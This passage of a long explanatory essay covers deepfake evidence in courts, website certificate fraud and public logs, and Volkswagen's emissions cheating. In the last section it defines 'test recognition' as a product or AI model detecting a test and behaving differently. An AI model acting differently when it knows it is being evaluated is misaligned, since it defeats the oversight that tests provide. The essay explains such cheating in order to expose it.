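A court can accept a photograph even when no eyewitness can confirm what it shows. In a bank robbery case that reached a federal appeals court in 1976, the camera started only after the tellers were in the vault, so none of them could confirm what it had recorded. Other witnesses, who were not present at the robbery, explained how the bank loaded the film, what started the camera, who held the film afterwards and how the lab developed it, and the court accepted the photographs.

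Under the "silent witness" theory, footage is evidence in its own right if someone can show that the system that made it works reliably. In effect, the court relies on the footage's provenance instead of an eyewitness. This was fairly safe for a bank's camera, because the bank had little reason to frame a particular person and film was hard to alter convincingly.

When photographs were new, judges often asked to see the negative, according to the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025). Courts could compare a print with its negative, much as they could check a medieval land agreement against the king's copy. A digital photograph has no negative, and a copy of the file can be identical to the original.

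Diamantis and colleagues quote a leading legal treatise, which found that federal courts rarely exclude photographs and that software for faking them had not made judges more cautious.

### Rule 901 and the draft Rule 901(c)

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets the standard for authentication in US federal courts. The person presenting an item must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. If they do, the judge normally admits the item, and the jury decides whether it is genuine. For a recording, a witness who says "that's my brother's voice" will usually be enough.

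The judges and lawyers who advise on these rules have drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for suspected AI fakes. The draft rule has two steps and appears in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee.

| | Rule 901 now | Draft 901(c), step one | Draft 901(c), step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must offer evidence | Presenter | Challenger | Presenter |
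| What it must support | The item is authentic | Generative AI fabricated some or all of it | The item is authentic |
| How strong it must be | A reasonable jury could agree | A reasonable person could agree | The judge finds it more likely than not |
| If it falls short | The judge excludes the item | The ordinary rule applies | The judge excludes the item |

Suppose a judge thinks a video has a 30% chance of being genuine, but accepts that a reasonable jury could believe the witness who vouches for it. The ordinary rule would let the jury see the video, but step two of the draft rule would require the judge to exclude it.

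The first step protects people with genuine recordings from having to defend every one of them. The second exists because an honest witness may not be able to spot a good fake. According to the committee's explanatory note, a witness's knowledge will not usually be enough at the second step, although it is enough under the ordinary rule. Unless the court decides otherwise, the challenger must also give reasonable notice before trial so that the presenter has time to respond.

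The draft covers only generative AI. Someone who suspects an opponent edited a video by hand would have to rely on the ordinary rule. The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, favours this limit because it avoids unnecessary costs and because older kinds of fake are easier to detect. But a challenger may have good evidence that a video is false without knowing which software produced it.

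### Two cases under the draft rule

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a California housing dispute. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in one of the plaintiffs' videos, Exhibit 6C, had a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitching movements, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. She concluded that the video was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a recording, and threw out the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI but not proved it, and she refused.

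Under draft Rule 901(c), the defendants could have used the same flaws to pass step one, preferably with an expert to explain them. The plaintiffs would then have had to show that the video was probably authentic, for example by producing the original file and the phone that recorded it, or by bringing the witness to court. Their complaint that nobody had proved the use of AI would not have helped them, because they would have had the burden of proof. However, the draft rule applies only when a party makes a challenge, and in this case the judge spotted the fake herself, through flaws that a better fake would not have had.

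In *State v. Amyda*, decided in October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court considered a video of someone sexually abusing a woman while she slept. The woman had received the video, but the police never found the device that recorded it and could not trace the file's history. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that she recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough to authenticate the video under Iowa's version of Rule 901. The defence lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that this video was one.

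That argument would fail at step one of the draft rule, as the case against Mumler did, because evidence that fakes are possible is not evidence that a particular picture is fake.

The defence might have done better with a list that Capra proposed in September 2026. The list names eight facts that could help a challenger pass step one, according to Brinsa (2026), a commentator who summarises the committee's papers in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. One is that the presenter has only a copy of the file, and another is a gap in the record of who held it. Both might apply to the Iowa video. If a judge treated them as enough, the prosecution would have to prove that the video was probably authentic without a device, a file history or a witness who remembered the event.

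It might still succeed. Anyone who faked the video would have needed to know what the woman's bedroom, clothes and body looked like, as well as the defendant's tattoo, and few people would. But in another case an abusive former partner might know all of this, so a judge would have to consider who could have made the fake and why. Files also often go missing for innocent reasons. If a missing file were always enough for step one, most people who received a recording by phone would have to defend it.

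The retired judge Paul Grimm and the professor Maura Grossman would set the thresholds differently. They would also start by asking whether a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the item. If so, the presenter would have to show that its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect, as NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) explains. This would let a judge consider how much harm a vivid fake might do, but the test would be less predictable for litigants than "more likely than not". According to Starling Lab (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies the subject at Stanford, thinks courts already have the tools they need.

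### How often judges see suspected fakes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Of the 931 judges who responded (45% of those surveyed), only 15 reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake (committee meeting papers, 2026).

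Ten of the 15 judges had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. A third of the 15 wanted to amend the rules, compared with 55% of the judges who had not dealt with a challenge. The judges with experience may have found the existing rules good enough, but a group of 15 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The survey measured challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. One judge's answer led to a case in which an informant had given the US government false audiovisual evidence, and an innocent person was indicted because of it. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. The court records of the original case contain no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic, and nobody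 has established that AI was involved.

State courts may also see more fakes than federal courts. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images. In a custody dispute, a parent may have a strong motive, private photographs to work from and little money for experts.

### Can people recognise a fake?

A jury can still hear arguments about authenticity after a judge admits a recording, so it matters whether jurors can recognise a fake. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly worse than chance, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

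Participants scored no better than chance on images and audio, where they too often accepted fakes as genuine. On video and text they scored below chance and too often dismissed genuine items as fake. Legal training made no difference. Participants were most confident about the kind of item they judged least accurately. They became less confident after finishing the task, but the size of the drop had little to do with their scores.

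To see what such scores mean for a trial, suppose, with invented numbers, that a juror accepts 70% of genuine audio clips and 70% of fake ones. With equal numbers of each, the juror is right half the time. The likelihood ratio of "it sounds real to me" is 70 ÷ 70, or 1, so the juror's impression is worthless as evidence. If the same juror accepts 40% of genuine videos and 45% of fake ones, the ratio is about 0.9. With equal numbers of each, a video that looks real to this juror is then slightly more likely to be fake than genuine.

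With only 28 items, a few genuine videos that happen to look artificial could pull the score below chance, so the result does not mean that jurors should believe the opposite of what they see. The study is strong evidence against relying on how a recording looks or sounds. It is weaker evidence about how well a whole trial works, because jurors also learn who made a recording and hear witnesses questioned about it.

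It also weakens the case for leaving the decision to judges. The law professor Rebecca Delfino proposed that judges rather than juries should decide authenticity, partly because jurors can't reliably detect deepfakes. She told Law360 that the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). If legal training doesn't help, judges are no better than jurors at spotting fakes. But judges can hear from experts before trial and keep a doubtful video from the jury.

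Wang and colleagues propose a lower initial threshold than the draft rule. A challenger would need only a specific reason to believe that AI had made or altered the item, and the presenter would then have to show that it was probably authentic. Judges would routinely consider technical tests, the file's provenance and expert help, without treating any one as decisive. The proposal would catch more fakes but also make more people pay to defend genuine recordings.

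### The October 2026 panel and the state of the draft

On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel of experts in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarks (hidden patterns that mark an image as AI-made), so there is no universal check. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell the output of recent models from genuine media.

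IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) led with OpenAI's warning. Both speakers have good access to the technology, but they have also worked on media-labelling systems, which become more valuable if detection fails. The panel also included Farid, the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, a government standards expert and specialists who work with digital evidence in court.

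The eight signs on Capra's list fit the view that courts will have to look beyond the picture itself. Brinsa points out that people could see or hear at most two of them in the item. The rest concern things like the file's timestamps, its history and whether other evidence contradicts it.

The draft rule has not been adopted and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided against an amendment for now because courts had dealt with so few examples, but it wanted to have a text ready. The October meeting was meant to help the committee decide whether any rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

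Delfino estimates that waiting will leave judges without new tools for at least three to five years. Writing a rule too early also has risks, such as defining AI in a way that soon becomes outdated. Keeping a finished draft in reserve shortens the delay but does not remove it, because the committee must still notice that fakes have become common, and the survey suggests that it could easily miss them.

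### Signed records of where a file came from

If nobody can tell from a recording whether it is genuine, courts need better evidence of its history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is developing a way to attach that history to the file, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*.

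A camera that follows the C2PA standard calculates a hash of the picture when the photographer takes it. It puts the hash into a record with details such as the time and the camera model, signs the record with a secret key stored in the camera, and saves the record inside the file. Anyone with suitable software can check whether the picture has changed since the camera signed the record.

Most photographs are edited, so the standard also covers changes. If a reporter crops a signed photograph in a program that supports C2PA, the program makes and signs a new record that lists the crop, contains a hash of the cropped picture and refers to the camera's record. A newspaper can then see that the picture came from a camera and that the reporter cropped it.

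Many ordinary actions break this chain. A program that does not support the standard may drop the record when it saves the file. Social networks and messaging apps often remove it too, and a screenshot is a new file with no link to the original. If a program changes the picture but keeps the old record, the check fails. The failure alone doesn't show what changed, because brightening a dark photograph can produce the same error as replacing someone's face.

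A valid record does not prove that the scene was real either. A forger can display a fake on a good screen and photograph it, and the camera's record of taking that picture will be accurate. Forgers can also exploit flaws in the camera. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a photographer found that one model's multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture the camera had not taken. Double exposure was also one of the methods witnesses suggested Mumler had used.

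A missing record counts heavily against a file only if most genuine files have one. Few cameras and phones sign recordings today, and many records are lost before the file reaches court. Suppose that only 5% of genuine videos arrive with their record intact and that fakes never have a valid one. A court that was 80% confident that a video was genuine would still be 79% confident after finding no record. If signing became common, people with old phones would find it harder to prove what they had recorded.

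Farid has suggested that AI companies store a hash of every image they generate, with details of when it was made and by whom, so that courts could ask them about a suspicious image, according to Government Technology. A match would be strong evidence that the image was AI-generated. But an ordinary hash changes if someone re-saves the file, so the companies would need fingerprints that survive small changes. Failing to find a match would not show that an image was real, because people can run some AI models on their own computers, where no company keeps a record.

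Brinsa worries that courts will come to favour whoever controls a file's history. A company with a professional archive can easily produce that history, but a tenant who received a threatening video through a messaging app may have only the copy.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Some defence lawyers have already begun to claim that genuine evidence is AI-made, according to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*. Such claims are an example of the liar's dividend.

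Judges can limit unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court agreed that a trial judge could stop a defendant from demonstrating how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing linked the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the judge overturned the result.

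Canadian judges have similar guidance. Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because deepfake technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand. An Ontario court took this approach in 2025 when it rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Jurors may still be hard to reassure. Farid told Axios that claims of fakery could gain acceptance where people do not trust the police.

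The best experimental evidence comes from politics. In 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. These denials won back some support among participants who had read about the scandal, but had little effect on those who had watched a video of it.

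The difference is encouraging for courts because it suggests that a recording was still hard to explain away. But the researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was cheap. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study were too ready to dismiss genuine videos, even though nobody had told them the videos were fake.

Knowing about deepfakes may also make people less sure of everything. In a British experiment published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Few were deceived, but many who saw a version that did not reveal the trick were uncertain about it, and those who were uncertain tended to trust news on social media less. Jurors differ from people scrolling through the news because they must reach a verdict and a judge controls what they hear. There is little direct evidence of how often falsely claiming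 that evidence is fake changes a verdict.

### How much depends on recordings

The philosopher Don Fallis worries that AI-made recordings make videos less informative, but fellow philosopher Regina Rini thinks the greater danger is to the reliability of what people tell each other. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because people have more reason to speak truthfully when a recording might expose a lie.

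Suppose a witness thinks there is a 40% chance that a camera caught what happened. If jurors always believe footage, a lie has a 40% chance of exposure. If they believe it only half the time, the chance falls to 20%. On Rini's account, fakes could therefore make testimony less reliable even when nobody presents a recording.

Joshua Habgood-Coote replies that people never trusted recordings on their own. People have manipulated photographs since the early days of photography, but they remained useful because professional photographers developed standards and punished those who broke them. He expects similar standards to work for video, with help from measures such as banning forums where people share deepfakes.

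Diamantis and colleagues doubt that this would protect a court, because nobody can be punished for a fake that goes undetected, and most litigants are not professional photographers with a reputation to lose. They make a similar objection to Keith Raymond Harris, who advises people to judge a video by whether they trust its source. His advice works for viewers choosing a news channel, but opponents in a lawsuit rarely trust each other.

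One answer is for courts to treat recordings more like testimony. They dealt with lying witnesses long before cameras existed by questioning them and comparing their stories with other evidence, and they can do the same with the person who presents a video. Rini's argument goes too far if it implies that testimony was of little use before people could record each other.

Courts find it much harder to return to testimony when there is no witness to question. The tellers in the vault saw nothing they could compare with the film, and the woman in the Iowa case was asleep. A recording is also most valuable in such cases, because it shows something no honest person could otherwise describe.

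Habgood-Coote's emphasis on social practice is more useful here than his critics acknowledge. A court can still have good reason to trust footage from a bank that has no stake in the case and can explain how it keeps its recordings. A video from a litigant's own phone lacks those safeguards. As fakes get better, who made a recording and how it was kept will matter more than anything visible in it.

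## Fraudulent website certificates and public logs

Anyone can copy a bank's website exactly, so customers can't recognise the real one by looking at it. Their browsers instead check its certificate, a small signed file that links the site's name to a public key.

### What a certificate proves

A digital signature shows that someone holds a particular secret key, but not who that person is. To connect the key to a name, the bank applies to a certificate authority, or issuer. The issuer checks that the applicant controls the site's name, then signs a certificate stating that the name and the public key belong together. When a customer visits, the bank's computer sends the certificate and uses the secret key to show the certificate is its own. The browser accepts the certificate if its signature leads back to an issuer on the browser's built-in list.

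A fraudster who registers a name resembling the bank's can get a genuine certificate for it, so the certificate does not show that the site is honest.

The bigger weakness is that any issuer on the list can sign for any name. The bank may have chosen a careful issuer, but browsers will also accept a certificate for the bank's name from the most careless one. A serious break-in at any issuer therefore puts every site at risk. If a browser trusts 100 issuers and each has a 1% chance of such a break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one is 63%.

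### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. Browsers around the world trusted it, and the Dutch government used its certificates for official services. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. The security firm Fox-IT later identified 531 false certificates covering 53 names, though there may have been more (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012, *Black Tulip*, final report).

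One false certificate worked for any address ending in google.com. In August someone used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably reading their traffic and possibly collecting their passwords. Many browsers check with the issuer that a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar, the issuer of this one, recorded checks from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address.

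Those queries were a form of source confirmation, but they didn't protect anyone. DigiNotar's server rejected only certificates the company had cancelled, and its staff didn't know this one existed. On 1 September the company switched to approving only certificates on a list of genuine ones, which is how positive pay works for cheques.

DigiNotar had missed an earlier chance to stop the attack because a routine test that compared its certificates with its office records had stopped working. When staff repaired the test on 19 July, they discovered a mismatch. They cancelled the false certificates they could find, hired a security company and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem.

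The public found out because a Gmail user wrote on a Google support forum on 28 August that Chrome had blocked the site. Google, which makes both Chrome and Gmail, had built an extra check for its own certificates into the browser. A browser without that check would have accepted the false certificate.

Investigators could not determine how many false certificates existed, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with the logs. The software could also have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones, so nobody could safely cancel only the false ones. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Its customers had to replace their certificates, although the Dutch tax administration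 kept using some with extra precautions.

### How public logs work

DigiNotar's collapse prompted engineers to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) specified in *Certificate Transparency*. Each log is *append-only*, which means that people can add entries but nobody can remove or alter one unnoticed.

Suppose a baker wants a certificate for bakery.example. The issuer checks that she controls the name, then signs a draft certificate and submits it to several logs. Signing a false draft counts as issuing a false certificate. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the draft within a fixed time. The issuer puts these timestamps in the finished certificate, and the baker installs it on her site.

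A visitor's browser checks the promises along with the issuer's signature. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs. Meanwhile, the baker, or a monitoring service working for her, searches new log entries for bakery.example certificates that she did not request.

Someone who steals an issuer's key must now either log a false certificate, where the website's real owner can see it, or keep it secret, in which case these browsers will reject it. The logs don't stop an issuer from signing a false certificate, and they don't identify which entries are false. A false certificate can also do harm before its entry appears or the owner reads it.

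### How a tree of hashes proves an entry

Medieval landowners had to trust the king's clerks to keep the rolls honestly. Certificate logs require less trust because anyone can check them using hashes.

Here is a log with four entries. Real logs use SHA-256, but this example uses two-digit hashes so that the sums are easy to follow.

| Entry | Certificate for | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| A | bakery.example | 12 |
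| B | bank.example | 47 |
| C | school.example | 33 |
| D | museum.example | 81 |

To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The log combines A with B, then C with D, and then combines the two results:

$$
\begin{aligned}
AB &: 3 \times 12 + 7 \times 47 = 365 \rightarrow 65 \\
CD &: 3 \times 33 + 7 \times 81 = 666 \rightarrow 66 \\
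\text{Root} &: 3 \times 65 + 7 \times 66 = 657 \rightarrow 57
\end{aligned}
$$

The log signs and publishes the final number, 57, which is called the root. If the school wants proof that its certificate is in the log, the log sends it two numbers, 81 (the hash of D) and 65 (the hash of A and B together). The school works out its certificate's hash, 33, combines it with 81 to get 66, and combines 65 with 66 to get 57. This matches the published root, so the certificate is in the log.

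If the log had replaced the school's certificate with one whose hash was 34, the same steps would give 69 and then 78 instead of 57. A cheat could easily find other two-digit hashes that lead to 57, but this would not be easy with SHA-256.

The proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to it. A log of four entries needs two hashes, one of eight needs three, and one of about a billion needs 30. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, less than a page of plain text.

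A similar check shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose it adds two more, with hashes 25 and 14. They combine to give 73, and combining the old root with this gives a new root:

$$3 \times 57 + 7 \times 73 = 682 \rightarrow 82$$

Anyone who saved yesterday's root, 57, needs only the number 73 to confirm that today's root, 82, still includes all four of yesterday's entries in their original order.

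A dishonest log operator could still show the victim's browser a version of the log with a false certificate and show everyone else a version without it. Each version would pass these checks. But the operator would have to sign both roots, and anyone who compared the two conflicting signed roots would have proof of the cheating. Laurie and colleagues wanted browsers and monitors to exchange roots regularly, but left the method for a later document.

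### How the logs exposed Symantec

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, an issuer owned by the security company Symantec, signed a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome already required this type of certificate to be logged, and Google found it in the logs, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. Symantec said the certificate came from an internal test. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think anyone had used it against Google's customers.

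Symantec then disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in the logs within minutes. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt the figure of 23. After another audit, Symantec reported 164 more certificates for real sites and 2,458 for domain names nobody had registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

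In January 2017 a public posting drew attention to more questionable certificates. An investigation then found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out how Chrome would gradually withdraw trust, ending in October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another issuer.

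Browsers dropped DigiNotar within days, but Chrome took more than a year to finish dropping Symantec, to give websites time to change issuers. Browsers are likely to give large issuers more time than small ones, because warnings on all of a large issuer's customers' sites would cause chaos. The threat of losing browsers' trust is therefore weaker for the issuers whose mistakes could matter most.

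Log timestamps later gave browsers a less disruptive option. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust after six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Certificates logged by 11 November 2024 would keep working until they expired. Entrust could not evade the cutoff by backdating new certificates, because the timestamps came from independent logs.

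These decisions give a few browser makers great power over issuers. Google also runs its own issuer, so it has a commercial interest when it drops a competitor. Outsiders can at least check its reasons against the logs and public incident reports.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Logging a false certificate is useful only if someone notices the entry. The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer, Fina, signed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was signed.

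Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the unauthorized certificates because it operates logs and offers customers a service that warns them about unexpected certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits three failures. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. It also filtered alerts poorly, so staff could not keep up with the number of certificates issued for the company's many names. Because there were too many alerts, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its names.

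Cloudflare also mishandled two private reports from outsiders. It began to investigate only after Zhang (2025) posted a public message, *Incident Report*, to a mailing list. Within two days, others on the list had found additional suspicious Fina certificates, including one for an address belonging to the software company Oracle.

Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing, entered the addresses by mistake and destroyed the secret keys, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates but could not verify that the keys had been destroyed. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not.

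The discovery was also partly luck. Most of the software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged. An attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against any such program that trusted Fina, and monitoring the logs would not have revealed it.

Small organisations are less likely than Cloudflare to watch the logs at all. The warnings reach only owners who have arranged to receive them, as with the land registry's email alerts. Outsiders can sometimes help, but only the owner knows for certain which certificates are unauthorised.

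### Certificates that expire sooner

Once someone discovers a false certificate, the issuer can revoke it, or cancel it before it expires. Revocation is unreliable because issuers may act late and browsers have to learn that the certificate was revoked. A browser that asks the issuer about every certificate may load pages slowly or get no answer. Expiry is much more dependable because the browser only has to compare a date with its clock.

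In April 2025 issuers and browser makers voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstentions. All four browser makers voted in favour. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* gives the timetable.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
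| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

If a thief copies a site's secret key at a random moment, the site's certificate will on average have half its life left, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 days under the final one. Shorter lifetimes also help when a website changes owners, because the previous owner may still hold a certificate that was accurate when the issuer signed it.

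Shorter certificate lifetimes would have done little for DigiNotar's victims. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, only two days before the Gmail user's warning. An intruder who still controls an issuer can also issue another certificate.

More frequent renewal has drawbacks too. Visitors to a site that fails to renew on time will see a warning, so owners need software that renews certificates automatically. A company with 10,000 certificates would also see about 78,000 new log entries a year if each certificate lasted 47 days, compared with about 9,200 if each lasted 398. Software would have to recognise the expected entries, or the alerts would be as hard to use as Cloudflare's were.

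### When the mathematics fails

Logs and certificates depend on digital signatures. A large quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes in use, because it would solve some mathematical problems much faster than an ordinary computer. The US standards agency NIST has therefore been looking for replacements. One candidate was HAWK, developed by a team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

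HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

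The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. At a billion steps a second, the attack would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to reach its intended security, which removed much of its appeal.

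The attack doesn't threaten the signatures that websites use today. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic says the method doesn't work on the other candidates. The discovery also came at the right time, since NIST publishes candidates so that people can attack them before anyone relies on them. Researchers had already found that another candidate, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

But the result weakens one common reason for trusting a signature scheme, that experts have tried to break it and failed. Their failure is good evidence only if they would probably have found any serious flaw. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding its flaw. Older schemes have survived far longer, but AI models can now search for flaws that people missed.

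Nobody can be sure which scheme will fail next, so systems should be able to replace one without being rebuilt. The original log design was weak in this respect because it required SHA-256 for hashes and allowed only two types of signature. It listed the ability to change them as a possible future improvement.

Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to reject certificates from issuers whose keys use P-256, a common signature method. This is part of a faster move towards signatures that can resist quantum computers. Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired certificates depends on such an issuer key, but nearly all of these will expire before the deadline. Most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing. The change would have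 been much harder if certificates lasted five years.

The new signatures are also much bigger. A signature can take as little as 64 bytes today, but one leading replacement needs 2,420. A certificate with its issuer's signature and signed promises from two logs would therefore carry 7,260 bytes of signatures. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) propose that issuers certify a site by adding it to a log of their own, which other organisations check and sign. The certificate then includes a short proof like the school's. If the browser already has a recent, trusted root, the certificate needs no signature. Chrome plans to support the new design.

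Replacing a signature scheme is harder for documents that people need to keep. A website can get a new certificate in minutes, but the person who signed a contract twenty years ago may not be alive to sign it again. If the old scheme breaks, anyone could forge such a contract and give it an old date. The owner of a genuine contract can guard against this by putting its hash in an append-only log while the scheme is still secure. Someone who later forges the signature can't backdate an entry in the log.

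## Car emissions tests and products that recognise a test

A digital signature or a public log can stop someone from altering a test certificate, but neither would have exposed Volkswagen, because its certificates were genuine. Its diesel cars passed the laboratory test, and the instruments measured their exhaust correctly, but the same cars emitted far more on the road. The certificates misled in the same way as the genuine bank statement of a loan applicant who had borrowed from a friend to raise his balance.

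Volkswagen's cars relied on *test recognition*, in which a product or AI model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

### A test with a published timetable

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage health and help form smog. To sell a new type of car in the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from only one member state's authority. In 2015 the main evidence on emissions was a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. Cockerill's 2026 judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, an English case about diesel cars, describes the test almost second by second.

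The car stands on rollers in a room kept at 20 to 30°C, after at least six hours at a similar temperature. The driver follows a speed line on a screen. A 195-second town pattern, with peaks of 15, 32 and 50 km/h, runs four times, followed by a 400-second section that reaches 120 km/h. The test covers 11 km in just under 20 minutes. The laboratory collects the exhaust and calculates the average nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The limit for a diesel car was 180 mg/km under the Euro 5 standard and is 80 mg/km under Euro 6.

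A fixed pattern lets authorities compare cars fairly and lets a second laboratory repeat the result. It also lets an engineer know exactly what a car will do during the test. The US test followed a different pattern but had the same weakness. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes US regulators' finding that Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise a test. A car on rollers can speed up and slow down for 20 minutes without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road.

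According to Cockerill, a Volkswagen in Europe might start a journey in test mode and leave it after a few seconds, once the driver accelerated in a way that didn't match the test. In test mode the engine sent more exhaust gas back into the cylinders. This lowers the temperature and the amount of oxygen there, so less nitrogen oxide forms, but the engine burns fuel less efficiently and makes more soot. An expert in a French case, apparently about the same type of car, estimated that using the test settings on the road would have cut nitrogen oxides by about half, but raised carbon dioxide and some other pollutants by about 5%.

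Regulators already knew about this kind of cheating. A member of the European Parliament later recalled that six truck makers had used such software in the United States in the early 1990s. He proposed the EU's ban on "defeat devices", which became law in 1998. A defeat device is, roughly, anything that senses driving conditions and weakens the emission controls in normal use. But authorities mainly checked cars with the same test that a defeat device could recognise. A dirty car with the right software would pass just as a clean car would, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was close to 1, and repeating the test did not help to tell the two apart.

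### Three cars and a portable instrument

Researchers at the European Commission found that emissions from diesel cars on the road exceeded European limits by four to seven times on average. This prompted the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, to pay West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesels sold in the United States. The university received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

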